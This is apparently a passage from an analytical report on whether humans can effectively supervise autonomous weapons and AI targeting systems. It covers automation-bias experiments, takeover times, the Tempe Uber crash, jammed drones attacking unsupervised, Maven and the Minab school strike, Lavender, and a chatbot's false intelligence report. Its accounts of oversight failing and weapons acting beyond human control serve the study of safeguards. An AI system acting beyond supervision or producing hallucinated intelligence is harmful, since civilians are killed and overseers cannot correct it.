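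A supervisor can stay skilled if she keeps doing some of the work herself. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) found that people monitored automation better when tasks passed back and forth between them and the machine.

### Advice about whom to kill

Researchers have begun to test automation bias in tasks that resemble military decisions. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission, run with 135 students in a laboratory and then with 423 people online. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each. A symbol on each picture marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion,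 answered again, and then chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

To make participants take the task seriously, the experimenters showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. The robot warned that it could be wrong. Its advice was random, and it disagreed with the participant half the time.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
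| Changed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Accuracy before the advice | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

Making the robot more humanlike had little effect. Online, people changed their identifications in 65% of disagreements with a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box, and in 68% of those with a talking humanoid.

Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people strongly tend to overtrust unreliable AI. The drop in accuracy is real, but the participants had little way of discovering that the robot was useless, because nobody told them which answers were correct. A student who was right 72% of the time would agree with a random adviser in about six of the 12 rounds, and with an adviser who was right 90% of the time in about eight. Few people could tell the two advisers apart from that difference. The experiment therefore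 shows how readily people defer to an untested adviser when they are unsure of themselves. This is somewhat different from failing to notice a fault in a familiar machine. An operator who receives new targeting software may well be in the participants' position.

People did not abandon their own judgement completely. They were more likely to keep their initial answer when it was right and when they had felt confident in it. They were also less willing to change their minds after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that real decision-makers might likewise resist bad advice to kill more than bad advice to hold fire.

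*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a larger sample of about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its wings. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

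Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. This is much lower than Holbrook's figures, but it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, about half of it would have contradicted the participant. If people hardly ever changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, they changed their answers in nearly half of the disagreements.

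The main finding is that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after its advice. They did so 25% of the time, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a case of a little knowledge making people overconfident. The result for experts is uncertain because only 25 participants answered both of the questions about AI correctly.

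Changing an answer is also an imperfect measure of bias, since half the advice was right. The average participant had identified only 2.65 of five aircraft correctly during practice, hardly better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses little by accepting another person's guess.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were of similar age and had also attended university. The cadets changed their answers less often, but the size of the difference is unclear because the paper's tables give 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, while its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer for an adviser described as extensively tested (8.5%) as for one still in testing (4.6%), a distinction the civilians did not make. Whether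 the adviser was human hardly mattered to the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues read this as evidence that military education and exposure to AI can help, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets' greater skill may be a simpler explanation for part of the result. In practice they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the civilians, so they had better reason to trust their own judgment. The civilians had also taken part three years earlier, in 2022, when people had less experience of AI.

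In all these military experiments, the adviser gave an opinion on something already in front of the participant, so the experimenters tested wrong reports but never missing ones. Nobody had to notice an aircraft that the system had failed to show or a part of the town that the drone had skipped. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well soldiers would catch an incomplete search.

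### Students, pilots and soldiers

Most participants in these experiments were students working for course credit or people taking part from home. Crews have more training, know their equipment and have far more at stake. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task bears no resemblance to how soldiers identify targets, and they call for tests on people with military, police or medical experience.

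Professional experience has not helped much with finding rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals (radiologists and airport security officers). *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that drivers are also less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, radiologists miss up to 30% of their targets and baggage screeners up to 95%, although rarity is unlikely to be the only reason for these rates.

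The evidence on automation bias is more mixed. The cadets did better than civilians, but they were still students taking a quiz with no consequences. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often against other instruments and made fewer errors. However, making pilots accountable did not produce this benefit, so careful pilots may simply feel more accountable.

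Supervisors also probably perform better in the laboratory than they would in service. Skitka's aid went wrong 12 times in a little over an hour, far more often than anyone would tolerate in a weapon. Her students worked for minutes at a time with breaks, and the instruments that could expose the aid's mistakes were always accurate and in view. A soldier at the end of a night watch may have a poor picture, no second sensor and a machine that has not failed in months.

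Even so, people catch many mistakes. Skitka's students noticed 59% of the events that their aid failed to announce, and rejected about a third of its wrong instructions. Holbrook's participants kept their own identification in at least a third of their disagreements with a robot, although most of them rated it as highly intelligent. The calculations for the search munition showed that a supervisor who catches even half of a machine's wrong reports can greatly reduce attacks on false targets.

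Commanders cannot safely take a supervisor's word for how carefully she checked. When Mosier and colleagues asked the pilots afterwards how they had reached their decisions, some remembered seeing signs on their instruments that they had expected but that had never appeared.

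## Is there time to step in, and what happens when the link is lost?

A supervisor who notices a failure may still notice it too late. Her time budget is the number of seconds between the first sign of the failure and the harm. She can prevent the harm only if

time to notice + understand + decide + send the command + stop the machine < time budget

The last two steps depend on the equipment. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 56 metres in two seconds. If its video takes one second to reach her and her command takes another second to travel back, the drone flies that far between an event and the arrival of her command, even if she reacts instantly.

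A failure may give no sign until the harm is done. The Patriot crew at Dhahran had days to restart their system but did not know they needed to.

### The van at the checkpoint

The van that Root described to Nextgov/FCW, approaching at 55 miles an hour (24.6 metres a second), would travel about 370 metres in his 15 seconds.

Suppose the soldiers need two seconds to notice the van, five to see that the driver has ignored a stop sign and a flare, three to decide, one to give the order and three to stop the van. That makes 14 seconds, which leaves one second, or 25 metres. If they rely on a camera and its alert comes four seconds late, the van has already covered nearly 100 metres and they are three seconds short.

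The driver also needs time to respond. If he takes 1.5 seconds to react to a warning and then brakes fairly hard (at half the acceleration of gravity), he needs about 6.5 seconds and 100 metres to stop. A flare fired when the van is 80 metres away is a poor test of his intentions, because even an innocent driver could not stop in time. The soldiers could only watch for signs that he was slowing down.

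A commander can gain time by slowing the traffic. Obstacles that held vehicles to 20 miles an hour over the same 370 metres would give the soldiers 41 seconds.

A machine may instead be set to fire unless a supervisor stops it. If it mistakes a van full of children for a threat, the harm comes when it fires, which may be well before the van arrives. If it announces its target four seconds before firing, the supervisor has four seconds to stop it, even if the van has been in view for ten.

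### Tempe, 2018

The best public record of a supervised machine failing within seconds is of a fatal car crash. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car that Uber had fitted with its self-driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the system and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

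| Seconds before impact | What the car's software did | What the operator was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object, not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Reclassified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
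| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognized an emergency, but held back from braking for one second and gave no alert | About to look up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Began to steer |

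The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip. Its sensors detected the woman in good time, but Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Whenever the software reclassified her, it also discarded the record of where she had been, so as she walked across the road it kept treating her as a new object with no history of movement. The operator received no alert about any of this.

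Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to recognize the danger herself during that second. Based on the speeds the car recorded, it was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. It could have stopped in about 21 metres by braking as hard as the road allowed. But Uber had limited the software to gentler braking, which would have needed about 27 metres, and had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

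The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and begin to respond. The lower figure assumes that the operator would not have seen the woman until the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB gave the operator 1.9 seconds to start braking, apparently by subtracting the roughly two seconds the car needed to stop. This is a cautious figure, because a braking car covers only about half as much ground in those two seconds as one at full speed. By the distances in the NTSB's report, the operator could have started braking up to 2.7 seconds after the curve and still stopped in time.

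The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing the risks poorly and for doing too little to keep its operators attentive. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into this one. In a later test at a British research centre, a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

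The operator's inattention explains why nobody braked, but the design required almost full attention, because an operator who relied on the alert would have had 0.2 seconds to react.

### How quickly people take over

Driving researchers have measured the time people need to take control from an automated car. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies, which reported 520 average times. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. The longest average came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown. People who had more time generally took longer, perhaps because they checked their surroundings first.

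Holding a phone or other device added an average of 1.33 seconds to these times, while having taken over once before in the same experiment cut them by one second. In experiments that compared the two conditions, drivers took over about 0.6 seconds sooner with an alert than without one. But only 34 of the 520 averages came from drivers who had no alert, so there is much less evidence about failures without an alert than about failures with one.

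The mean of 2.72 seconds is about as long as the Tempe operator would have had by the more generous calculation, and longer than the NTSB's figure of 1.9 seconds. An attentive operator might have reacted faster than the drivers in these studies, many of whom were busy with something else. Uber also told its operators to keep their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake.

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) warn that a time budget based on the mean takeover time will leave slower drivers too little time. A mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds are typical of the experiments they list. If takeover times with those values follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, one driver in 20 will need more than about five seconds.

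Simulators can give different results from real cars. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, drivers needed an average of only 1.14 seconds. They were probably the companies' own test drivers, who expected to intervene.

Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve when drivers get more warning time than they need, but get worse when the warning comes much too early, partly because drivers may take it for a false alarm. Some cars warn too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two real cars signalled the driver to take over about half a second before they left their lane.

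In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) studied failures that came with no alert. In a driving simulator, the automated steering developed an error partway round a bend, and the car drifted towards the edge of the road. Participants had to notice the problem and pull a paddle to take over. On some trials they also had to listen for certain letters in a stream of spoken ones, to occupy their minds while leaving their eyes free.

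Earlier laboratory studies had found that people respond to an obvious silent steering failure within one or two seconds. In this experiment, the severity of the error and the presence of the listening task affected how quickly people responded and how much their responses varied. Mole and colleagues used the results to simulate plausible failures on the road and predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes. Real drivers may do worse, because each trial lasted only 15 seconds and contained at least a slight steering error, which gave participants good reason to expect one.

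These takeover times are a rough guide to how long the supervisor of a weapon needs to notice an obvious problem and move her hand, but we can infer very little from them about how long she needs to understand the problem. A driver who sees an obstacle usually knows what to do about it, and braking for nothing seldom kills anyone. The supervisor of a weapon may have to decide from a blurred picture whether a vehicle is a launcher or a bus, and if she wrongly stops an interceptor, a real missile may get through.

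The air defence accidents suggest that understanding a situation can take far longer. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute and still got it wrong, and on the *Gettysburg* the order to cease fire came almost five minutes after the first report of the mistake. This happened even though both crews had advantages over the average driver, including training and colleagues to share the work.

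### One person, many machines

Suppose the supervisor is watching ten vehicles instead of one, and looks at each for six seconds in turn, so a full round takes a minute. If one fails at a random moment and she can tell as soon as she next turns to it, she will see the failure after 30 seconds on average, and after almost a minute at worst.

Whether that is soon enough depends on how much time she has. If she has 15 seconds and needs five of them to understand, decide and act, she must turn to the failing vehicle within ten seconds.

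| Vehicles | One full round | Average wait | Chance of looking within 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 seconds | 6 seconds | 83% |
| 5 | 30 seconds | 15 seconds | 33% |
| 10 | 1 minute | 30 seconds | 17% |
| 50 | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 3% |
| 100 | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | under 2% |

She could look at each vehicle for three seconds instead of six, which would cut the average wait for ten vehicles to 15 seconds. But if such a short look reveals a failure only half the time, she will need two looks on average, 30 seconds apart. The average time to notice the failure then rises to 45 seconds, so she would have done better to look for longer. If the failure does not show on the screen at all, she will not find it however often she looks.

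A supervisor of 100 robots cannot rely on checking each in turn. She would have to give orders to whole groups and use software to flag the robots that need attention. This shortens the wait for failures the software can detect, but not for silent ones.

Alerts can also arrive together. If an enemy jams the radio signals in one district, ten robots there may alert their supervisor at once. At six seconds per alert, she reaches the last one after 54 seconds. Her average workload doesn't predict this delay, since she may have had nothing to do for the previous hour.

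### What a machine does when the link fails

Jamming can also stop her commands from getting through. Without a link, she cannot see what the machine is doing or stop it, and the machine has to follow the instructions its designers or operators gave it beforehand. They have four basic choices for those instructions.

| Instruction | What it risks |
|---|---|
| Return to base | The search stays incomplete, and the enemy may follow the machine to its launch site. If the jamming also blocks satellite navigation, it may get lost. |
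| Hold position and wait | The machine uses up its battery and is easy to shoot down. |
| Continue searching, but don't attack | Nobody can correct the search, and the results arrive late or not at all. |
| Continue attacking | Nobody can stop a mistaken attack. |

The first two choices let an enemy end a search by jamming the link. They are also safe only if the people who rely on the search know that it ended early. A drone that turns back halfway down a street when it loses its link causes a silent failure if the map still shows the whole street as searched.

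If the link is lost, a weapon with a human in the loop cannot attack, but one with a human on the loop can carry on with nobody able to stop it, unless it is programmed otherwise. On Sharkey's scale, jamming moves a weapon with a human on the loop from level 4 to level 5.

Suppose a supervisor stops four in five of a search munition's false reports, but the link fails halfway through the search. By the formulas in Kish and colleagues' model, the munition would hit its target 68% of the time and attack a false target 8% of the time if the link held. If the link fails and the munition carries on alone, those figures become 64% and 17%. If it abandons the search instead, they fall to 35% and 5%. Compared with carrying on, abandoning the search prevents about seven in ten of the false target attacks but loses nearly half the hits, which gives armed forces under heavy jamming an obvious reason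 to let the weapon carry on.

Many drones already fly the last part of an attack without a link to the operator. Ukrainian units use drones that resist jamming and can finish an attack on their own, according to Charter 97's *NYT*, a summary of New York Times reporting. A person has usually chosen the target before the software locks on, so the main danger is that something changes afterwards. In 20 seconds, a person walking at an ordinary pace covers nearly 30 metres, enough to bring a bystander from the next house to the target.

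Other drones keep searching. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian forces intercepted a Russian V2U in October 2025 and describes it as a drone that identifies and selects targets by itself. Such a drone has the same risks as the unsupervised munition, and they grow with the area the drone covers.

Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* points out that a remote off switch works only while the link works and the software still responds to commands. The article contrasts this with the Patriot batteries of 2003, whose crews could walk up to the system and disable it. A malfunctioning weapon far from its operators could go on attacking until it ran out of ammunition or somebody destroyed it.

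The link can also fail without warning. If the screen keeps showing the last picture it received, the supervisor may spend much of the time she has to step in looking at a view of the street that is half a minute old. If she sends a stop command and gets no reply, she cannot tell whether the machine stopped, never received the command, or received it and failed to act on it.

### The Ukrainian test

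Drones reportedly killed people with no human supervision in two cases from the war in Ukraine. New Scientist reported the first case on 10 June 2026. Its source was a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026).

InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) identifies him as Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the chief executive of the drone maker Aero Center. He described a single test in which quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to an AI mode called "Terminator", which was meant to find and attack any target in a set area. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) puts the number of drones at ten. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищив український ШІ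 безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) adds that they lost contact with the operator when they entered the area. The loss of contact seems to have been planned, since the drones were set to search and attack on their own from that point.

Nobody reports seeing the drones kill anyone. According to InternetUA, human pilots later flew other drones over the area and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and Kokhanovskyy's side concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. They may well be right, but this was a heavily contested part of the front, and the soldiers could have died from something else. The pilots could also have missed other bodies. If ten drones attacked and the pilots found two dead, it would be useful to know what the other drones hit.

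The accounts do not fully agree on the date either. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024. Сизов also dates it to about two years earlier, but places it during Ukraine's counter-offensive, which was in 2023. Small Wars Journal treats the whole story as unconfirmed.

Kokhanovskyy, the head of a company that makes drones, says the test took place. He is in a position to know, but he also has an interest in showing what drones can do. A Ukrainian commander quoted by InternetUA said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people always make the key decisions. This does not contradict Kokhanovskyy, who described a one-off test.

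Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs people only for the last step, according to Small Wars Journal. If that step is approval, one person spending six seconds on each of 64 simultaneous requests would need more than six minutes.

### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

The evidence for the second case is stronger. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone that killed them. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises that report in detail, including its evidence from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and investigators who examined the wreckage.

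They say the drone was one of about six flying together, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The Molniya drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Each carried a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. According to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets. The Russians had not encrypted the drone's computer, so the experts could see stored pictures of the terrain, which would help the drone stay on course. They could also see code that they say showed what kinds of target it had learned to recognize.

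Some of the drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact. Reporters saw the wreckage of two and photographed the computers inside. The newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, so its readers have to rely on Ukrainian officials' statement that it was the same kind.

A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone. It is weaker evidence that software chose the target, because a drone that followed stored pictures to a fixed point on the map would not need an antenna either. The claim that software chose the target depends mainly on the code, and the only people reported to have examined the code are experts working with the Ukrainian side. They are probably right about what the code does, but Ukraine is a party to the war, and outsiders have not been able to check the experts' findings.

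Even on the Ukrainian account, people made a large part of the decision. Operators had directed the drone towards a particular petrol station, as The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) also reports. The software was meant to pick the exact point to hit once the drone arrived, perhaps the propane tanks, but it apparently never reached that stage. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians.

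If so, the immediate cause of the deaths was a navigation failure rather than a wrong choice of target. A pilot with a live picture might have seen the building and steered over it. But a supervisor protects civilians only if he is trying to, and this pilot would have flown on to blow up fuel tanks at a petrol station in a city, which might have killed the same people or others.

Both sides are still experimenting. Ukrainian officials told the newspaper that Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that Ukraine was testing AI systems that select their own targets in Russian-held Crimea. Meduza notes that nobody had reported any deaths from the Crimean attacks. But without a link to the drone, an attacker may not learn whom it has killed unless someone goes to the site.

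## What happens when the system searches records and not ground?

Military staffs choose many of their targets before any aircraft takes off, and they increasingly use software to search for them. The software searches satellite pictures, intercepted messages and databases, and proposes targets for a person to approve, but it does not fire weapons. It is at level 2 on Sharkey's scale if it offers a list to choose from, or at level 3 if it proposes one target for approval.

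The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the US military. According to Defense One (2026), Maven's main functions are to generate targets, match weapons to them and assess the damage after a strike. To generate targets, it cross-references public information with classified sources such as the databases of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Some of its parts are AI models that each do one narrow task, such as detecting objects in satellite imagery.

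Suppose one of these models detects a row of long buildings beside a pier. The software looks up the coordinates, finds a database entry for a naval base, adds some radio traffic from the area and puts the site on a list with a suggested weapon. The officer who reviews the list sees a proposal supported by three sources. If a fourth source contradicts them but the software can't access it, the officer will see no sign of this on the screen.

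### Gaps in the records

Software can read every entry in a database within seconds, but it has then searched only the database. The search looks complete even though the world may have changed since someone last updated the entries.

Suppose 1% of military buildings pass into civilian use each year. After seven years, a list of 1,000 such buildings includes about 68 that are now civilian. The software checks the list against every other source it can reach, and these sources reveal half of the changes. Removing those buildings leaves 34 civilian buildings among 966, or 3.5%. A second check against the same sources would find none of the 34. To find more of them, somebody has to connect another source or take new pictures.

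Armed forces also keep lists of places they must not attack, such as hospitals and schools. A list can be nearly complete and still miss the places that targeting software is most likely to propose. If a country has 10,000 schools and 9,500 are on the list, a test on randomly chosen schools would show that the list catches 95% of them. But the only schools that software will propose when it searches a database for military sites are those wrongly recorded as barracks or depots. If there are 20 of these, and the protected list was compiled from the same database, none of the 20 will be on it.

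### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission found that at least 156 people were killed, most of them children, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that found at least 123 children among the dead, and notes total death tolls as high as 175.

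There is little doubt about who fired the missiles. By 11 March a US military inquiry had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and had used outdated targeting data, according to a New York Times report cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). In September the UN mission said it had "reasonable grounds to believe" the same, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). A criminal court would apply a higher standard. The US military had still not officially accepted responsibility when Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, changed its procedures, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*.

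The UN mission also concluded that the missile was aimed at the school. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone knew it was a school, since a planner who mistook the building for a naval facility would still have aimed at it.

That seems to be what happened. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on Los Angeles Times reporting, explains that the United States had once classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Analysts later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

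The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the target data was 10 or 20 years old.

The planners used pictures that were seven years old, according to the New York Times. That would date the pictures to about 2019, the year the analyst noticed the changes. They may therefore already have shown a school to anyone who looked closely, in which case their age was only part of the problem.

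The reviewers may also have had some warning. According to Σγούρδου (2026), in *CNN*, a Greek summary of the network's July reporting, American personnel ignored warnings that the database contained old information. This is compatible with the story of the lost note, because the note concerned one building and the warnings seem to have concerned the age of the entries. An officer who knows that an entry is old knows that the search behind the proposal was poor, even if he does not know that the building has become a school.

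### How much of it was Maven's doing?

*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day, in an operation that Maven made possible. The Decoder reports that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic and built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets that day. The two accounts do not establish that the targets Claude suggested were the ones American forces struck.

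They also do not establish that Maven proposed the school. Maven may have proposed it based on the old entry, or planners may have taken the building from an existing list and used Maven only to assign a missile and a time. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* reports that Louis Mosley, a Palantir executive, called the system "instrumental" to the American war effort in Iran. Mosley has an interest in selling the system, and his remark does not show what it did for any particular target.

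The officials who spoke to Bloomberg about the Pentagon's unreleased review named flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI as contributing causes. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", includes only one of these causes. According to Erfan's summary, the military relied on the system for work that used to take human analysts hours.

The wrong entry was older than the war and probably older than Maven's use of it. An analyst without AI who trusted the entry would have made the same mistake, as the old data from Syria suggests. But an analyst who spends hours on a target has a chance to become suspicious, and may find a source outside the database. Software that takes over the work removes that chance unless its designers provide a substitute. On the public evidence, the data caused the error, and the way the military used the software probably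 made it less likely that anyone would catch it.

The pace is harder to judge. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but staff can review targets long before a war begins, and Central Command did review its targets before the operation. If a proper check takes three hours, 1,000 targets need 3,000 hours, or one 40-hour week for 75 analysts. The US military can manage that if it has the analysts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

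American procedure includes a step called target vetting, in which analysts check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The step is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone carried it out for the school. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. If analysts did vet the target, they missed an error that an analyst had noticed seven years earlier. If they didn't, the people who left the step out were more at fault than the software.

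A useful check would have needed to examine something other than the entry, such as the analyst's note, a recent picture or a public map. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing entries with services like Google Maps and sending any disagreement to a person. This is sensible because the people who label schools on public maps are not copying from an American military database, though it would miss a school that nobody had labelled.

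Palantir has since changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before it recommends a target, according to Keating. Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its own use of AI to verify intelligence. The software might identify the next such school if it flags an entry that nobody has confirmed for seven years, or searches the databases that Maven could not reach before, but it will repeat the same error if it only rereads the old entry.

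Outsiders cannot yet tell which of these it does, and the official findings might not settle the question. The military opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed people who took part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) recounts an October Bloomberg report that the findings had been nearly ready for months and that the Pentagon would withhold them until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon does not appear to have released them since.

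### Lavender

The search at Minab was for a fixed building. In the early months of the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, the Israeli military reportedly used a system called Lavender to search for people. The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine first reported this in April 2024, in an article by Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender used surveillance data to rate almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A person might score higher for sharing a chat group with a known militant or for changing phones often. At one point the system had marked as many as 37,000 people.

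The officers said the military approved Lavender for wide use after staff checked several hundred of its names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. Keating, citing the same article, writes that soldiers often served as a "rubber stamp" for a system that was wrong as much as 10% of the time. One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

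The Israeli military disputed this, saying it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people soldiers may attack, and said its rules require analysts to examine every target independently.

The two accounts overlap. A database that cross-references sources could also produce ratings, and a rule requiring independent examination does not show how long the examination took in the first weeks of the war. The accounts differ mainly on what soldiers did with the names. Six officers describing the same practice is substantial evidence, but the officers are anonymous, and no public inquiry has checked their statements against the military's records.

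If their account is right, the check could remove very few errors. Suppose Lavender produces 1,000 names, of which 100 are wrong, and half of the wrong names belong to women. A reviewer who rejects every woman leaves 50 wrong names among 950, or about 5%. If the software had already filtered out most women, he would remove almost nobody. In either case, he has no way to recognize a man the system has mistaken for a militant.

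The officers said such mistakes arose when police or civil defence workers communicated in patterns like those of militants, or when a man had the same name as a militant or had acquired a phone that once belonged to one. Catching the last kind of mistake would take far longer than 20 seconds, because the reviewer would have to find out who was using the phone now, perhaps by comparing the voice on recent calls with an older recording.

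Even when the system identified the right man, a strike could kill the wrong people. According to the officers, the military often bombed these men at home, and sometimes the man had left before the bomb fell, though his family might still be there. Checking his identity would not have revealed this, because finding out who was inside required a search of the house. The 10% figure therefore leaves out most of what a commander would want to know about the risk to civilians. It also does not measure how many militants the system missed.

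The decision to accept errors was more at fault in this case than hidden errors were. According to the officers, the military knew roughly how often Lavender was wrong and still let reviewers spend only seconds on each name. A reviewer can process 180 names an hour at 20 seconds each, but only six at ten minutes each. At the slower rate, 37,000 names would take more than 6,000 hours, or about 150 people working for one week. As with Minab, a large army could have done this work if it had been willing to attack more slowly.

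### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated through the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, but the error was caught in time. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

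Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarizes the account of CNN's four sources. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft had taken off, and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

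One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The claim about war is a guess about how China would have responded. The Pentagon did not reply to CNN, and Central Command had no immediate comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The sources are anonymous, and CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying or, according to Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026), whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

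These gaps make it hard to say exactly how the chatbot went wrong. It may have invented the nuclear parts, a fault known as hallucination, or misread an ambiguous item, since many industrial goods have both civilian and nuclear uses. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) in May that the US military knew about hallucination and several other AI weaknesses but did not yet have sufficient fixes for any of them.

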